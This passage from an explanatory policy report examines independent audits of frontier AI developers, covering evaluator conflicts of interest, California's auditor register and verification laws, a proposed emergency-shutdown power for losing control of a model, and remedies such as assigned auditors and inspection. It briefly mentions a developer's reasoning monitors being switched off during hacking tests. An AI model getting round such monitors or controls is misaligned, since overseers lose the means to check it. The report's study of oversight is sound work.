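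If an evaluator is as likely to leak as an employee, METR's six-person team raises Anthropic's risk of a leak by only about 0.2%. But unlike employees, evaluators may see the plans of several rivals, so one careless person could expose more than one company.

Attackers could also target an evaluator's own computers. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that stored several developers' secrets would attract more capable attackers, which is a good reason to keep the material on the developer's own machines, as OpenAI did in its pilot.

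Evaluators also need to keep their tests private, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating proprietary systems, calls it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Testing on the developer's machines protects the developer's secrets but may expose the evaluator's tests.

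Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary helps only if the auditor can trust the system that wrote it. Much of what an auditor needs is less dangerous to share than the model's weights. For example, a log showing that an alert went unanswered for two hours might embarrass the developer but would be of little use to a competitor.

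## Registering and licensing AI auditors

Developers have so far decided which evaluators get access and how much they can see, and some developers also pay their evaluators. An auditor who wants more work from a company has a reason to be lenient.

Bond ratings had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that had bundled mortgages into a bond paid an agency to rate the bond's safety, and it could hire whichever agency offered the best grade. A US government inquiry later found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI audits could repeat the mistake.

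Letting sellers shop around for ratings inflates grades even when every rater is honest. Suppose each of three raters has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. A seller who consults all three and publishes only the best opinion can publish a clean one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If all three had to publish, the chance that none mentioned the flaw would be 0.8% (0.2³).

AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't name them, but Rif Saurous of METR made a similar point at a state Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the pressure on it must come mainly from its need for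 access.

A simple inequality describes the temptation. Leniency pays when

r × V > q × L

An auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing future work from the company, and one who writes a lenient report risks a loss if somebody discovers the leniency. Suppose the future work is worth $2 million and a harsh report lowers the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. Being harsh then costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If discovery would cost $10 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, being lenient costs $200,000 on average. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 6% before honesty cost the auditor less than leniency. Few auditors calculate like this, and many would be honest at their own expense, but over time the lenient ones would win more of the work.

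### California's register

California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one of which, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count. A study of whether a model can plan a cyberattack might not, if no state law depends on the answer. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's current work could therefore fall outside the register.

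To register, an auditor must provide its contact details, a list of the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and the procedures and standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't require an exam, but the people on each audit must together have the necessary skills. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement.

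The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It can't evaluate its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the company.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.
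- Individuals can't look for a job with the company while they are auditing it.

A company can still choose and pay its own auditor, because reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as a forbidden tie. But the first rule might exclude Accenture because it has a business built on Claude, although Accenture's work inside Anthropic may not be a covered audit.

The bill's restrictions on auditors joining companies they had audited became weaker as it progressed. Earlier drafts would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, and the California State Assembly described committee amendments to an earlier version as restricting the "revolving door" between auditors and these companies. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job at a company days after signing a report on it.

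An audit report must include the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggested ways to correct problems where appropriate, and an account of whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also list the audit's limitations, including important gaps in access, and this list could be the most useful part. An auditor in Apollo's position would probably have to record that OpenAI had selected which staff the auditor could interview. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

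Auditors must keep their reports and the supporting evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through a state website, and an auditor can't punish its employees for doing so. The state may then investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

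This system depends heavily on complaints. Outsiders will usually not see the audit report, and a client has little reason to object to a lenient one. That leaves mostly the auditor's own staff to complain, so the chance of discovering a lenient audit may stay low.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The state can recover the cost of running the register through registration fees. If 100 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but a three-person firm might not.

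### A voluntary tier of approved auditors

The other law, SB 813, lets the state recognise some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out roughly this process:

1. California's Government Operations Agency consults working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and publishes its criteria.
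2. An auditor applies, describing its qualifications and the tests and methods it intends to use.
3. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses.
4. Once approved, the IVO reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any relevant changes to its governance or funding.
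5. The agency can suspend or end the approval under procedures it has yet to write. They must take account of misleading statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

An IVO may accept payment from the company at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO may still have an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again the next year.

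Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but SB 813 may give them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the earlier example of the patient who took her blood thinner before an operation, the chatbot's supplier could tell the jury that an IVO had audited it. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the clause's meaning is unclear.

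The patient's lawyers could use the audit too. If the IVO had recommended checking every answer about medicines and the supplier had ignored it, the report would be good evidence of carelessness. A company that foresees this may ask for a narrow audit, or choose an auditor known for mild recommendations.

Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines on 18 September in Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

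| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic backed both bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Since the laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, these endorsements are only weak evidence of how the companies would react to compulsory audits.

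### The plan of November 2026

The executive order also asked for advice on stronger rules, such as making the largest developers accept IVOs on site. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released it on 18 November.

Under SB 53, developers design their own ways of managing risk and government can check their claims, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Under the report's plan, the state would instead set minimum standards itself. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

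Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and assess the models continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how they would have sufficient access and give regulators unredacted findings. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of OpenAI's current agreements, which let the company withhold information from reports. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. Compulsory audits would make a licence valuable, so the threat of losing it would deter IVOs more than it does in a voluntary system.

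The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors to companies, which would stop a company from shopping for a lenient one. A surcharge on audit fees would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. The surcharge is harder to justify as a safety measure, because it would make audits more expensive without paying for more auditing. Unless the state decided how thorough each audit had to be, companies would have another reason to order less thorough ones.

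State officials could also order an emergency shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

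This would let the state act on an auditor's warning without the developer's consent, but only in extreme cases. An auditor might have noticed within days that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off during the July hacking tests, but the state could have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Officials would also need a lesser power, such as ordering a company to suspend one test until its monitors were working.

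Other proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research, and would let the state cap that amount. An auditor would need fairly complete records of computing use to check those figures. The report covers only catastrophic risk, so its proposals wouldn't require audits of a hospital's chatbot, for example. The report argues that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to examine other harms later.

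None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act after he takes office in January. CalMatters quotes Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as encouraged that the report advances the discussion of independent evaluation. That statement does not endorse compulsory audits. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

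In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers California's plan much stronger than anything a government has proposed before. He points out that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature and that companies couldn't move all their researchers out of California within months. He openly supports the plan but expects a court challenge, which he thinks threatens it more than Congress overriding state law.

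### Illinois, the White House and Congress

Illinois law already requires annual audits from 2028, whereas California has so far decided who may audit without requiring any audits. A Californian licence would not automatically determine who may do the audits in Illinois, because AB 1405 covers audits for compliance with California's law.

An annual audit is a reasonable way to check who has the authority to stop a dangerous test. It works poorly for checking the models themselves, because at the recent pace the leading model would change about seven times between audits.

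The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed to a one-page White House accord. It encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company could satisfy that clause by paying an auditor of its choice to examine one model for a week. The accord may still help an evaluator in negotiations, because a developer that signed it would find it awkward to refuse all outside assessment.

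The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law and use independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check developers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the bill, had proposed in 2025 that government license private verifiers and let them compete for work. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients.

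OpenAI supports the bill's provision on IVOs. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, but Trahan was still reworking the text in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Making auditors less dependent

Each of the main remedies removes some of the reasons for leniency and leaves others.

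| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay into a common fund, which chooses and pays auditors | A company can't reward a lenient auditor with another contract | The company may still control access, and large contributors may influence the fund |
| The state assigns auditors | A company can't shop for a favourable opinion | Officials need to know which auditors are good, and companies may lobby them |
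| Auditors wait before joining a company they have audited | An auditor has less reason to please a future employer | The auditor's firm still wants the next contract |
| A public body inspects the auditors' work | Careless or lenient audits are more likely to come to light | Discovery may come after the harm |

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. At $500,000 each, $50 million would pay for 100 evaluators a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Anthropic also thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

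Contributions to the fund would have to be compulsory, or a company that disliked the fund's auditors could stop paying. METR's experience suggests that even an evaluator with secure funding could still be denied access, unless the law gives it a right of access.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

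The experiment introduced all of these changes together, so it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI company's practices, because a second team can retest the same chimney. To repeat an AI audit, an inspector would need the same version of the model, the same settings and the original records.

A waiting period is simple to enforce but reduces the supply of auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and people who understand frontier models often come from the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may hold shares they can't sell for some time. Someone who left a developer 13 months ago could therefore satisfy AB 1405's rule on past employment and still have a lot of money at stake, although the law's general rule on financial ties should exclude that person. Koivula and Tlaie also propose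 replacing a company's assessors after a set period. Because so few organisations are qualified, this would often mean replacing an evaluator that knows the company well with one that has to learn about it from scratch.

Financial auditing offers an example of how to oversee auditors. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Its inspectors check a selection of each firm's audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board can fine auditors or bar them from the work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

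The board found that auditors lacked enough evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It tends to select riskier audits, so these figures exaggerate how often this happens overall, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. But the figures show that two decades of inspection haven't made financial audits reliably thorough. They also show how much poor work could go unnoticed in a field where nobody inspects the auditors.

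California's agency could re-examine audits using the records that AB 1405 requires to be kept for ten years, but the law currently provides for investigations only after a complaint. If inspectors re-examined one audit in five and recognised leniency half the time, a lenient audit would have a 10% chance of being discovered. In the earlier example, that would be enough to make honesty worthwhile for the auditor.

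More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluation. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They want companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. If those groups all publish, a company can't use a mild opinion to hide a harsh one. Using several groups would be expensive, though, and would expose the company's secrets to more people.

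A state that could adopt only two of these measures should probably choose assignment and inspection. Assignment would stop companies from picking lenient auditors, and inspection would make leniency riskier for auditors. Neither measure would work without a legal right of access.

### When audits become compulsory

Companies that have to undergo an audit may do as little as the law allows. They may send a lawyer to every meeting and answer only the questions on the list, whereas a developer that invites an evaluator wants to learn something, or at least to appear to. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal requirement can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

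Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that a company will volunteer for tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both warnings can be right, because a law can raise the standards of the least careful companies and still tempt the better ones to do less than before. For catastrophic risks, raising the lowest standards probably matters more, since a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

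How much companies can get away with also depends on what the law requires auditors to examine. In guidelines for policymakers, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues advise looking at a company's internal incentives as well as its technology. They warn that a proper evaluation may require experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. A company could easily pass an audit that checked only whether it had a monitoring system, but it would have more difficulty if the auditor asked which managers could switch the system off and whether their bonuses depended on meeting a launch date.

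An earlier version of SB 813 included a way to reward companies for doing more than the law required. According to the California State Assembly, it would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies whose systems substantially exceeded the minimum. The enacted law has no such commission. The legislature could restore the advanced standards when it considers the November plan, and specify that meeting them counts for more in a lawsuit than meeting the minimum.
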